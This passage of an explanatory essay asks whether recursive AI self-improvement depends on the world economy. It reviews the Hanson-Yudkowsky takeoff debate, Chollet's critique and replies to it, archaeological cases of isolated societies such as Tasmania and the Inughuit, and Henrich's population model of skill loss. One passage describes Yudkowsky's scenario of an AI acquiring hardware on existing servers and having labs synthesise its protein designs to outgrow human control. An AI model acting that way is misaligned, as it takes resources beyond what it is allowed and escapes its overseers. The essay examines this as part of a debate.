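# Does recursive self-improvement need the whole world economy? What isolated societies suggest

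## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The argument from isolated societies is that an artificial intelligence (AI) without access to world trade and outside knowledge would stop improving, however clever it was. Some small human societies that lost contact with their neighbours stopped inventing, and a few lost tools they had once had. The usual example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia. Over the following millennia, its people stopped making bone tools. On this view, the people of such places were as intelligent as anyone else but had too few other people to learn from, and an isolated AI would be in the same position.

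The argument is aimed at an older idea, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the systems or methods that produce AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Much of the dispute is about whether this process could happen inside one project, which would then get far ahead of the rest of the world (a "local takeoff", or "foom" in the older debate), or only across the world economy as a whole.

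### Good's machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, stated the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

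That conclusion depends on a number Good did not supply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of local takeoff, tried to identify it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using an analogy from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron releases an average of k new neutrons by splitting atoms. After n rounds one neutron has become k^n neutrons, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came later, from the decay of fission products. If the immediately released neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

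For AI, k is how much each unit of improvement adds to the ability to improve AI further. The delay before that gain arrives also matters, because better software can help immediately while a new chip factory takes longer. If k is below 1, an AI that works on itself makes smaller and smaller gains and levels off. If k is slightly above 1, the world economy keeps growing exponentially, perhaps faster than now, and no single AI accounts for more than a small share of the progress. If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, one system can get far ahead of all the others.

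The isolation argument fits this analogy rather well, although Yudkowsky did not use the analogy that way. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape before they hit anything, and the builders in Chicago raised k by adding bricks. Someone who argues from isolated societies in effect claims that k is above 1 for the whole world and below 1 for any small piece of it.

### The case for dependence on the wider economy

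The economist Robin Hanson (1999) argued in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. His examples included space colonies and refrigerator-sized factories that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He suspected a psychological cause. For most of history, a tribe of a few dozen people made nearly everything it used, and he thought people still picture the future in units of that size, even though a worldwide division of labour made them rich.

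One of the dreams on Hanson's list was a "local singularity", in which a small group makes a sudden advance, uses it to make further advances, and outgrows the world. He thought this assumed that progress in the field depends only on advances in that same field, which the group can keep producing at will, and that this progress alone is enough to overtake everyone. He wrote that no technology had yet fit this description. Chip design, for instance, keeps getting harder, and it keeps advancing because a richer world can spend more on it.

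He then added that in the past, when regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. This sentence is the closest he came to the argument from isolated societies, and it includes no figures or examples of a society that went backwards. He also granted that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible. His claim was that small isolated producers get more capable over time, but their connected competitors do too and stay far ahead.

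Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps its improvements to itself, uses them to help its own toolmakers, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool requires "thousands of small insights" in addition to a few key ones, and that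 these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too slow. He wrote that the important thing is how quickly a competitor turns its output into its own resources or structure. Engelbart's engineers got better tools each year but kept the same brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking. Engelbart's failure is therefore evidence against the belief that a head start and good ideas are enough, but it is much weaker evidence about a process that does not rely on human brains. The evidence is also limited because his team lost its funding before finishing the experiment.

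In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained why a large community matters so much. Most small improvements, he wrote, come from people who build and use a thing rather than from research laboratories, so a thing improves more when more people use it. Everyone contributes in this way except those "stranded on an uncharted island". He still thought that machines able to do most human mental work might cut the doubling time of the world economy from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. He expected the whole economy to speed up together.

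Other writers have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who argues that as knowledge grows, a project needs experts in more and more fields, which sets a minimum size for any group that hopes to get ahead in all of them. Tomasik also reports an argument from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall that an AI trying to grow into a world power unaided would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their land, mines and machinery. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy the rest. This is the usual argument for trade: even if an AI were better than people at everything, including mining copper, it might still lose by mining copper because the same effort would earn more elsewhere. But Hall's argument is about what an AI would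 choose if it could trade, so it does not show how far an AI could get with nobody to trade with.

In a 2010 essay that Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*, the software engineer Ramez Naam used a real company, Intel, in place of UberTool. He described Intel as a superhuman intelligence that already improves itself. Its engineers design chips on computers, the new chips make the computers faster, and the faster computers run better simulations and take over more of the design work for the next chip. Despite this loop, Intel did not grow explosively. Like most large technology companies, it grew more slowly in percentage terms as it got bigger, which Naam attributed to negative feedback that sets in alongside the positive feedback. Intel's history shows that a self-improving loop need not run away even when it can trade with the whole world, but it doesn't show what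 such a loop would do in isolation.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding drew the most general conclusion from this. He argued that if a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on software, limits such as hardware and energy production would soon hold them up, and they would have to advance the entire economy to get past them. He therefore treated the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about whether the economy can. He allowed that growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thought recent trends in the economy and in hardware gave some reason to doubt that it would do so again.

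In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding challenged the common analogy that AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Early humans, he argued, probably had roughly our potential to learn mathematics and science, but had neither. These came thousands of years later, after people had shared knowledge and used it to build tools. He called that history a story of recursive self-improvement that took place between and around brains, each of which accomplishes little in isolation. If he is right, people who credit the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a better brain will expect too much from a better brain in a single machine.

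### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a fuller version of this case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky quoted the essay passage by passage and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

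Part of Chollet's case rested on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence fitted to a situation. Yudkowsky objected that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any pattern, whereas the real world has patterns. He gave the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next toss is heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule works well for any coin with a steady bias, without prior information about that coin. A person does better still by also noticing when heads and tails strictly alternate. Some learners are thus more general than others in any orderly world, and the theorem does not rule out an AI more general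 than a human.

Chollet also cited evidence about isolated individuals rather than societies. Children who grow up outside human society do not acquire language, he wrote, and a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". Yudkowsky accepted that human minds need other humans to develop, but denied that all minds do. He argued that because children have always grown up among people, evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them, so the absence of such brains in nature is little evidence about what engineers could build. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human play at the board game Go by playing only against itself. That shows a mind without teachers is possible, but leaves open the much larger question of whether such a mind could do science, where the rules are not given in advance.

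Chollet argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Human brains are all nearly alike, so differences among people cannot show what a very different mind would do.

Yudkowsky gave more attention to the idea that civilisation is the true inventor. Even if human brains can build an AI only in a group of a certain size, working for a certain time with certain tools, he wrote, it does not follow that a larger and faster mind, better suited to programming, would need the same group. He cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had pooled their ideas in an online forum under four chess masters. He concluded that people combine their thinking badly because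 speech carries so little information. The example is weaker than it looks because a chip factory, unlike a chess game, is too complex for one person to hold in mind. Kasparov had also learned his chess from other people's games.

Chollet's remaining objection was economic. He argued that software is one part of a larger process, and that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky said that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and is still growing. But he also imagined AI researchers sped up a thousandfold, with computers to use but no new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that progress might then be 50 times faster rather than 1,000 times. So even on his account, thinking is not the only input. Much of the disagreement is about how large that number would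 be.

He ended by asking about an AI that could work out which protein would fold into any shape it wanted, and so could build its own biology and then its own molecular machinery. In what sense would it still depend on most of what the human economy produces, and why would it not simply start building von Neumann machines, which make copies of themselves? Hanson's and Vinding's bottlenecks would indeed matter much less for an AI that had got so far. But in the scenario that Yudkowsky had sketched in 2013, the AI relies heavily on the world economy at first and outgrows it later. It gains access to more hardware on existing servers and has commercial laboratories make proteins to its designs. An AI with no suppliers from the start would need a different first step.

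### Why the leading country does not pull ever further ahead

Yudkowsky had also raised a puzzle that bears on isolation more directly than his exchange with Chollet does. If knowledge brings increasing returns, with each discovery making the next one easier, the country with the most knowledge should keep moving further ahead of the runner-up. Countries do not follow this pattern. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%.

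He answered that knowledge crosses borders, and that China was growing fast because it could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, he said, the ancestors of humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their improvements were genetic, and no gene for a better brain could pass into the chimpanzee population. A leader therefore keeps its lead, and can build on it, unless its improvements spread and let others catch up.

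Hanson can take this as confirmation that progress is a joint product, and Yudkowsky can take it as showing what would make AI different, since a project whose discoveries stayed inside it might behave like the early humans rather than like a country. But a leader loses its lead because knowledge flows out, whereas an isolated society suffers because knowledge stops flowing in. In the most local takeoff Yudkowsky imagined, projects publish little but still download large bodies of data. The Tasmanians could neither send knowledge nor receive it, so their history is relevant to an AI that receives nothing, but much less so to a secretive company that reads everyone else's papers.

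### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the argument from isolated societies runs as follows.

1. Human societies that lost contact with others stagnated, and some of them lost technology they had once had.
2. The cause was the small number of people in contact with one another, rather than any lack of individual intelligence or some peculiarity of the place.
3. Improving AI is technological work of the same kind, so it too depends on a large connected population and on the goods which that population makes.
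4. An isolated AI has no such population to draw on, and cannot make up for the lack by itself.
5. Therefore an isolated AI cannot keep making itself more capable, and may lose abilities it already has.

The first two premises are about people, and anthropologists can test them. The third and fourth extend the argument to machines. One can accept the premises up to the third and still reject the conclusion, because needing a large society does not mean needing a human one. Hall's own work shows this. *Self-improving AI* (Hall 2007) holds that the scientific community is the best example of unlimited self-improvement. Single scientists have slow memories, grow old and die, while science as a whole has no obvious ceiling. But Hall also argued that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community. An AI might then contain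 its own population. Yudkowsky made a related point against Chollet, that every human child has to learn everything from scratch, while software can copy what it has learned. He also noted that a worldwide economy of AIs trading improvements with one another could leave humans out almost entirely, because a new algorithm does not transfer to a human brain.

Few of the writers in this debate rely on all five steps. Only Hanson appeals to isolated regions, in his sentence about slower growth, but he rests most of his case on the division of labour. Vinding and Chollet reason from cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that generations build up beyond what one person could invent alone, and their isolated cases are single brains and single children. Naam argues from companies, and Hall's remark about trade is purely economic. The Tasmanian material comes from a separate literature.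 Jared Diamond brought it to a wide readership in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (1993), but he was asking what happens to people in isolation and wasn't considering machines.

### What "need" and "isolated" can mean

These writers often seem to contradict one another when they are answering different questions. To say that an AI needs the world economy can mean any of the following:

- **It needs the world to keep its present ability.** Without outside help it would decline, as a society does when it forgets how to make a tool.
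- **It needs the world to improve at all.** Left alone it could hold its level but not rise above it.
- **It needs the world to improve faster than the world outside.** Left alone it would still advance, but connected rivals would advance more quickly.

Hanson argued in 1999 that small isolated entities improve but still fall behind. If so, a local takeoff is unlikely, because it requires one entity to get far ahead of the rest. But his argument gives no reason to think that recursive self-improvement would stop. Chollet and Vinding make a stronger claim, because a bottleneck that nobody can get around would halt progress, not just slow it. The most drastic version of the argument is that isolation causes decline, and the only evidence for it here is that some small societies lost tools they once had.

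Isolation also has two forms. An AI can be cut off from information, receiving no new research, data or ideas from outside, or from supplies such as chips, spare parts, materials and electricity. Chris Hibbert (2000) had already remarked in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a mailing-list reply to Hanson's essay, that people depend on one another for inventions as well as goods. A data centre that receives power and hardware but no news of anyone else's research is isolated only from information. One that can read every published paper but buy nothing will run only until its machines wear out. Hanson's isolated regions lacked both their neighbours' goods and their ideas, so we can't tell from their slower growth alone which lack mattered more.

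## What happened to technology in societies that were cut off?

Societies have been isolated in different ways, and comparing them partly separates the effects of losing contact from those of losing trade. Aboriginal Tasmanians had no outside contact for thousands of years. The Inughuit of north-west Greenland were isolated for perhaps a few generations before they met other Inuit again. Britain after Roman rule kept its contacts but lost most of its trade. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restricted both, but had a population of tens of millions.

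### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. As the ice age ended, the sea rose and formed Bass Strait, now about 200 km wide. Dates for the separation vary because the sea took thousands of years to reach its present level. Many accounts say the isolation lasted about 8,000 years, while the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), dates the separation to between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Contact seems to have stopped completely until European ships arrived. The paper, which made Tasmania the standard example of technological loss, uses an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived. Other estimates range from 3,000 to 15,000.

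By then, he writes, the islanders had "likely lost, or never developed" bone tools of any kind, cold-weather clothing, fishhooks, tools with handles, fishing spears, barbed spears, fish and eel traps, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. Men hunted with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. The whole toolkit had about 24 items. People on the other side of the strait had almost all of those 24 items and hundreds more.

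For most of the technologies on the list, nobody can tell whether the islanders lost them or never developed them. Wood, fibre and skin decay, so the dated evidence is mainly bone. Bone tools on the island go back at least 18,000 years. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

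Fish bones show a similar decline. By Henrich's account, fish probably supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, second only to seals. By 3,800 years ago fish bones are missing from sites all over Tasmania, and Europeans later reported that the islanders refused fish with disgust. The archaeologist Everett Bassett, however, has suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that fish bones disappear from the later layers even though seal bones are still found there.

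The evidence for the loss of warm clothing is indirect. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the old bone tools to make warm clothes. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease and ochre on their bodies, so Henrich thinks that warm clothing and the bone tools may have disappeared together. His only evidence that Tasmanians lost boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets is that mainlanders had them, and mainlanders may have gained some of these after the strait formed. Dogs clearly reached Australia after that, and when Europeans brought some to Tasmania, Aboriginal hunters across the island quickly adopted them.

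The record is uneven in other ways too. *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that fifty years of systematic work have produced no indisputable site in the east from before the Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age. Knowledge of what people made before the separation therefore comes from other parts of the island. Much of the written evidence about technology at the end of the isolation comes from journals that the colonial official George Augustus Robinson kept between 1829 and 1834. Disease, dispossession and war had already devastated Aboriginal communities by then, and people may not have shown him everything they could make. Earlier writers claimed, for instance, that Tasmanians could not make fire, but a later review found that at least some groups probably could.

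### Did Tasmanians lose their tools or give them up?

Several archaeologists think that people stopped making these things for good reasons. R. L. Vanderwal suggested that the climate had grown colder and that grease and ochre may have protected people better than clothing did. H. Allen argued that it made sense to stop eating fish on an island with plenty of seals and muttonbirds. Others point out that grassland was replacing scrub at about that time, which made food on land easier to get. If people had used bone tools mainly for fishing or making clothes, giving up that activity would also explain why they stopped making the tools.

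Henrich answers that each of these explanations covers only one or two items. To explain the whole pattern, someone would have to show that bone tools, barbed spears, nets, durable boats and winter clothing were all bad choices, everywhere on the island, for thousands of years. He compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which lies ten degrees further south and is just as cold and windy. The Yaghan and Selk'nam peoples there also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, barbed spears, seal nets, fishing lines and capes of sewn skins. They used grease and ochre along with their clothes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. The comparison shows that people in such a climate could find these tools useful, but it can't show that Tasmanians were worse off without them.

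In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), Dwight Read asked whether the Tasmanians' simple technology was good enough for their needs. Skills take time to practice, so beyond some point a better tool may not be worth the effort of learning to make it. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), Henrich replied that a young hunter who has never seen anyone throw a boomerang cannot know how much effort it would take to master one. He could find out only by starting to learn, and later Tasmanian sites do not contain the many unfinished or badly made bone tools that such attempts would have left. This is a good explanation of why nobody took the tools up again, but a weaker one of why people dropped them, because the last generations to make bone tools knew how much effort they took.

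In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed the list of lost technologies. Citing Andersson and Read's *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (2016), they wrote that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Long after they stopped making them, Tasmanians were weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, mining ochre and making necklaces of pierced shells, all of which were harder. Henrich's model predicts that a shrinking pool of learners loses its most difficult skills first, so bone points should have outlasted the canoes.

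The two sides disagree even about the canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich had described them as crude canoe-rafts that women sometimes pulled along while swimming in cold water. Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered other parts of the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* but left Tasmania for a separate paper. They added that the theory depends little on this one case, since it also rests on experiments and on studies of other societies. That may be true of the theory, but the argument about isolated AI depends much more heavily on Tasmania.

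Climate may also have played a part. *The archaeology of isolation*, a study of the Furneaux Islands in Bass Strait, describes a group of people stranded on Flinders Island by the rising sea. They lived there alone until about 4,000 years ago, when the signs of habitation stop. Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, has a similar gap. Around the same time, the El Niño climate cycle began, the archaeological record changed in major ways in both Tasmania and the mainland, and bone tools and fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites. A change in climate could have altered what was worth hunting and making in Tasmania without any decline in skill. The same change may have been fatal for the much smaller group on Flinders Island, who had no neighbours to turn to.

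Another objection to the word "loss" is that it makes a successful people sound like a failing one. The archaeologist Rhys Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania, a phrase that Henrich rejects. People lived on the island for more than 30,000 years. Later in that period they made smaller and finer stone tools, some from stone found 80 km away, and they were expanding into new territory at about the time the bone tools disappeared. Their descendants, many of whom call themselves Palawa, live there today. On this evidence, isolation seems to have kept the toolkit small without putting Tasmanian society into general decline.

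### The Inughuit of north-west Greenland

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, numbered perhaps 150 to 200 in the early nineteenth century. Long stretches of glacier and sea ice separated them from other Inuit. When a British expedition under John Ross met them in 1818, they reportedly said they had thought they were the only people in the world. Nobody knows how long they had been isolated, but it was probably generations rather than millennia.

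The ancestors of the Inughuit had used kayaks, and archaeologists have dug up kayak parts in the district. But by the middle of the nineteenth century, the Inughuit made no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (pronged fishing spears), and their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnel that keeps the heat in. The usual explanation comes from oral history. In the early 1900s, the explorer Knud Rasmussen wrote down the memories of Merqusaq, an old man who had migrated to the area when he was young. The Inughuit had told the newcomers that a disease had killed their old people, that the young did not know how to build kayaks, and that the old kayaks had gone into the graves with their owners.

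Merqusaq's party were Inuit from Baffin Island in Canada, led by Qillarsuaq. Some fifteen or twenty of them reached the Inughuit around 1860, after a journey of several years. They showed their hosts how to build kayaks and use the bow and the leister, and the Inughuit resumed ways of hunting and fishing they had given up.

We can learn more from this recovery than from the loss. The animals were the same, the climate cannot have changed much in a few years, and the Inughuit were still a small society after fifteen or twenty visitors arrived. The main difference was that they now worked alongside people who could build kayaks. If the Inughuit had stopped using kayaks because they were not worth the trouble, seeing one would have given them little reason to start again. There was no similar test in Tasmania, because outsiders arrived there as conquerors.

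Later writers usually place the epidemic in the 1820s, but Ross's party had already described a people without boats in 1818. Either the disease struck earlier or the kayak had gone out of use for some other reason, such as heavier sea ice or a shortage of wood for the frames. By the 1860s, ships had been bringing wood to the region for decades, so the Inughuit may earlier have lacked wood as well as knowledge.

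An epidemic is also a different process from the slow erosion that Henrich proposes for Tasmania. Among fewer than 200 people, only a few dozen could have known how to build a kayak, and one bad season might kill most of them. In a large society, some of the experts would probably survive. A small society with neighbours can relearn the skill from them, but the Inughuit had lost the boats they might have used to reach any. Henrich gives a similar example from the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose people surely arrived in seagoing canoes but by the early twentieth century had only bamboo catamarans, which were too flimsy to leave the island group. In the nearby Banks Islands, people stopped making canoes altogether for a time, then gradually began making crude ones again. Henrich admits that the old reports of these cases are too sparse to favour any one explanation.

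### Britain after Roman rule

Roman Britain had roughly two to four million people, with towns, a standing army and coins. Potters in a few districts, such as Oxfordshire and the Nene Valley, made huge quantities of tableware on the wheel and sold it across much of the province. Roman rule ended in about 410. Within a generation or two, the large potteries had closed, and people no longer made bricks and roof tiles or built in mortared stone. No new coins arrived, and people stopped using the old ones. In the east they shaped their pots by hand, and in much of the west they used hardly any pottery at all. English potters began to use a slow turntable in about 700 and the fast wheel only in the ninth century.

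We know this mainly from rubbish, especially broken pottery, which lasts almost forever. Excavators find great quantities of it on Roman sites, including poor ones, but very little in the later layers above.

Neither small numbers nor isolation explains this very well. Nobody knows how far the population fell, but it was still far larger than Tasmania's. People also kept crossing the sea. Settlers came across the North Sea, and ships brought wine jars and fine dishes from the Mediterranean to Tintagel in Cornwall. Potters in northern Gaul, just across the Channel, never gave up the wheel, and people in Kent sometimes buried their dead with pots from there. Anyone in Kent who wanted to learn to use the wheel could have found a teacher within a few days' journey.

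Demand had disappeared. The Roman state collected taxes and paid its soldiers in coin, and the soldiers' spending supported markets far from the forts. A potter who sells thousands of pots a year can afford a wheel, a permanent kiln and a long apprenticeship, but one who makes a few dozen for the neighbours does just as well by hand. So a specialised craft can disappear when it loses its customers, even if the knowledge is still available nearby.

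Historians disagree about how sudden and severe the change was. Some potteries were already shrinking before 400, and wooden or leather vessels, which have rotted away, may have replaced some of the pots. Not every craft declined. The goldsmiths who made the jewellery in the early seventh-century ship burial at Sutton Hoo had royal patrons and were among the best in Europe.

Some of the lost crafts later returned from abroad. The monk Bede records that Benedict Biscop, who founded the monastery of Monkwearmouth in 674, brought masons from Gaul to build a stone church. Bede says he then sent for glassmakers, who taught their craft to the English. Yet in 764 a later abbot of the same monastery asked the bishop of Mainz for someone who could make glass vessels, because his own people did not know how. Foreign experts could teach a craft, as they did in Greenland, but apparently there was not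 enough regular work to keep it going.

### Japan under the Tokugawa

The Tokugawa shoguns closed most of Japan's borders in the 1630s. They forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, and the policy lasted until American warships forced a treaty on the government in 1854. The closure was never complete. Dutch merchants stayed at Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, Chinese merchants traded at the same port, and goods came through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. Japan had about 30 million people by the 1720s, when the government began regular counts, and the number changed little over the next century.

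Japan kept its crafts and improved many of them. In the seventeenth century it imported large amounts of raw silk from China. Japanese producers gradually took over that market, and when the ports reopened, silk became the country's leading export. Clockmakers adapted the mechanical clock, which Europeans had introduced, to show the Japanese hours, whose length changed with the seasons. Gunsmiths kept making guns, although popular histories sometimes say that Japan gave them up. They made fewer because the country was at peace, but in the 1840s they were still making matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned more than a century earlier.

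While Japan was closed, Europeans developed the steam engine, the railway and the telegraph, and Japan did not. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the closure. Like most of the world, China and India traded with Europe throughout the period and still had not industrialised by 1850. An open Japan might have received the new machines sooner, but there is no strong reason to think it would have invented them.

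Some knowledge came into Japan through Nagasaki, especially after the government relaxed its ban on foreign books in 1720. In 1774 a group of physicians published a translation of a Dutch book on anatomy. In 1850 the domain of Saga, on the island of Kyushu, followed a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. Saga had no foreign engineer and failed repeatedly before the furnace worked, but the manual was enough because it already had skilled metalworkers. Railways required more foreign help, and the first line, which opened in 1872, used British engineers and locomotives.

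### Few people, no contact and no trade

| Society | People | Outside contact | Outside trade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | About 4,000 (estimates vary) | None for at least 8,000 years | None | Bone points disappeared, stone tools improved |
| Inughuit | 150 to 200 | None for generations, restored around 1860 | Very little before 1860 | Kayaks, bows and leisters lost, then relearned |
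| Britain after 410 | 2 to 4 million under Roman rule, fewer later | Continuous | Much reduced | Wheel-thrown pottery and other crafts lost for centuries |
| Tokugawa Japan | About 30 million | Narrow | Small | Crafts kept and improved, industrial machines came late |

Japan fell behind without losing much technology, as Hanson expected of isolated producers in general. Tasmania may also be closer to stagnation than to loss, if bone points are the only definite loss on the list.

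The causes are hard to separate because Tasmania and the Inughuit had few people, no contact and no trade all at once. The Inughuit recovered their skills while their numbers hardly changed, which gives some reason to think contact matters in its own right. Britain had a large population in regular contact with its neighbours, but still lost specialised crafts when trade collapsed.

Two island peoples off northern Australia come closer to a controlled comparison. Henrich notes that the Tiwi, about 5,500 people who had very little contact with the mainland, had some of the simplest tools on record for getting food. The people of Groote Eylandt, who lived in the same climate but had a shorter crossing, stayed in contact with the mainland and had tools about as complex as expected for their climate. But contact brings both goods and ideas, so the comparison does not show which mattered. The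 Andaman Islanders, 80 miles off the coast of Asia, had more complex tools than expected for their climate. Henrich suggests that they had more contact with Asia than the Tiwi had with Australia, but he concedes there is little evidence for this.

None of these societies had both a large population and no outside information. Japan came closest, and it lost very little technology over more than two centuries.

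## Why would a smaller group lose skills it once had?

An epidemic can end a craft by killing everyone who knows it, as may have happened among the Inughuit. Henrich's paper on Tasmania describes a slower process that can happen without early deaths or anyone choosing to give up a skill. The craft gets worse even though each generation learns from the best living expert. Other anthropologists call this the treadmill model, because a population must keep producing improvements just to maintain its current level of skill.

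### How the model works

Suppose that N people in each generation learn to make fishing nets, and that a number, z, measures each person's skill. Every learner tries to copy the best netmaker of the previous generation. The learners can see what she does but must guess at some of her reasons, and they forget things, so most of them end up worse than she is. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

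Henrich drew these results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Statisticians use it for extreme values, and it suits a process in which each generation starts from the best of a sample. Here, α is the gap between the expert's skill and the most common result among her pupils, and β measures how widely the pupils' results spread. If a net is hard to copy but all the pupils make the same mistakes, α is large and β is small. If they make many different mistakes, β is large too, which helps the group because one of the odd attempts may turn out better than the original.

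Average skill changes from one generation to the next through a gain and a loss. The gain comes from choosing the best teacher. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people exceeds the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a larger group has a better best netmaker. The loss comes from copying her. The average pupil falls short of her by α − 0.577β, which is a little less than α because a few excellent pupils pull the average up. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears in the mean of every Gumbel distribution.) Subtracting the loss from the gain gives Henrich's equation:

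change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows if the result is positive and erodes if it is negative. The result is zero at the critical population, where N equals exp(α/β − 0.577).

If α is seven times β, about one pupil in 1,100 surpasses the teacher, and the critical population is about 616. With 400 learners, the chance that anyone in the new generation does better than the old expert is 31%, and average skill falls by 0.43β per generation. With 4,000 learners, the chance is 97%, and average skill rises by 1.87β per generation. The people in both groups are equally clever and learn in the same way. *Demography*, a textbook chapter, simulates the model person by person. In its simulation, a population needed about 639 learners to maintain this skill, close to the formula's 616.

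A group needs far more people to keep a harder skill. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. The table's last two columns give the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| α/β | Critical population | With 400 learners | With 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +1.57 | +3.87 |
| 6 | 227 | +0.57 | +2.87 |
| 7 | 616 | −0.43 | +1.87 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −1.43 | +0.87 |
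| 9 | 4,550 | −2.43 | −0.13 |

If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 400, its easier skills keep improving, but more slowly, while harder skills, with an α/β of 7 or 8, start to decline. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared.

He estimated that Tasmania's 4,000 inhabitants amounted to an effective population of about 800. He counted only adults of one sex, since men and women had different crafts, and left out older people, who seldom take up new techniques. By the formula, 800 learners can maintain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.3. A group's effective population can also exceed its actual size if its members often meet outsiders. Losing contact with the mainland would therefore have lowered Tasmania's effective population even if the number of people on the island had stayed the same.

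Small groups also lose skills by chance. Henrich imagines ten adults, of whom eight make barbed spears and two make plain ones. If children mostly copy their parents, a few accidents could leave the barbed-spear makers in the minority a generation later, and eventually there might be none. But he argues that chance would be no more likely to remove hard skills than easy ones, and that people could reinvent whatever they had lost. On the treadmill, someone may rediscover a lost skill again and again, but each time the copies get worse until it disappears.

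### Does skill go on falling?

In the basic equation, copying error, α, is the same at every skill level, so skill rises or falls for ever. Mesoudi, in *Model 9*, a tutorial on simulating the model, calls this unrealistic. He suggests that copying errors should grow as skill grows, because more elaborate techniques are harder to learn. Progress would then slow down and stop. Andersson and Read point out that a decline can stop in a similar way. A badly made bone point may also be simpler and easier to copy, in which case α falls along with skill until the decline stops.

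With this change, a population settles at the level where α equals β(0.577 + ln N), which is 6.57β for 400 learners and 8.87β for 4,000. A shrinking group then keeps a cruder version of a craft, and loses the craft altogether only if the version it can sustain is too crude to be worth making. In Tasmania, bone tools disappeared completely. Henrich writes that their quality fell gradually beforehand, as his model would predict, but Andersson and Read say there is no evidence that bone points got worse after the island was cut off.

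### Can learners find the best teacher?

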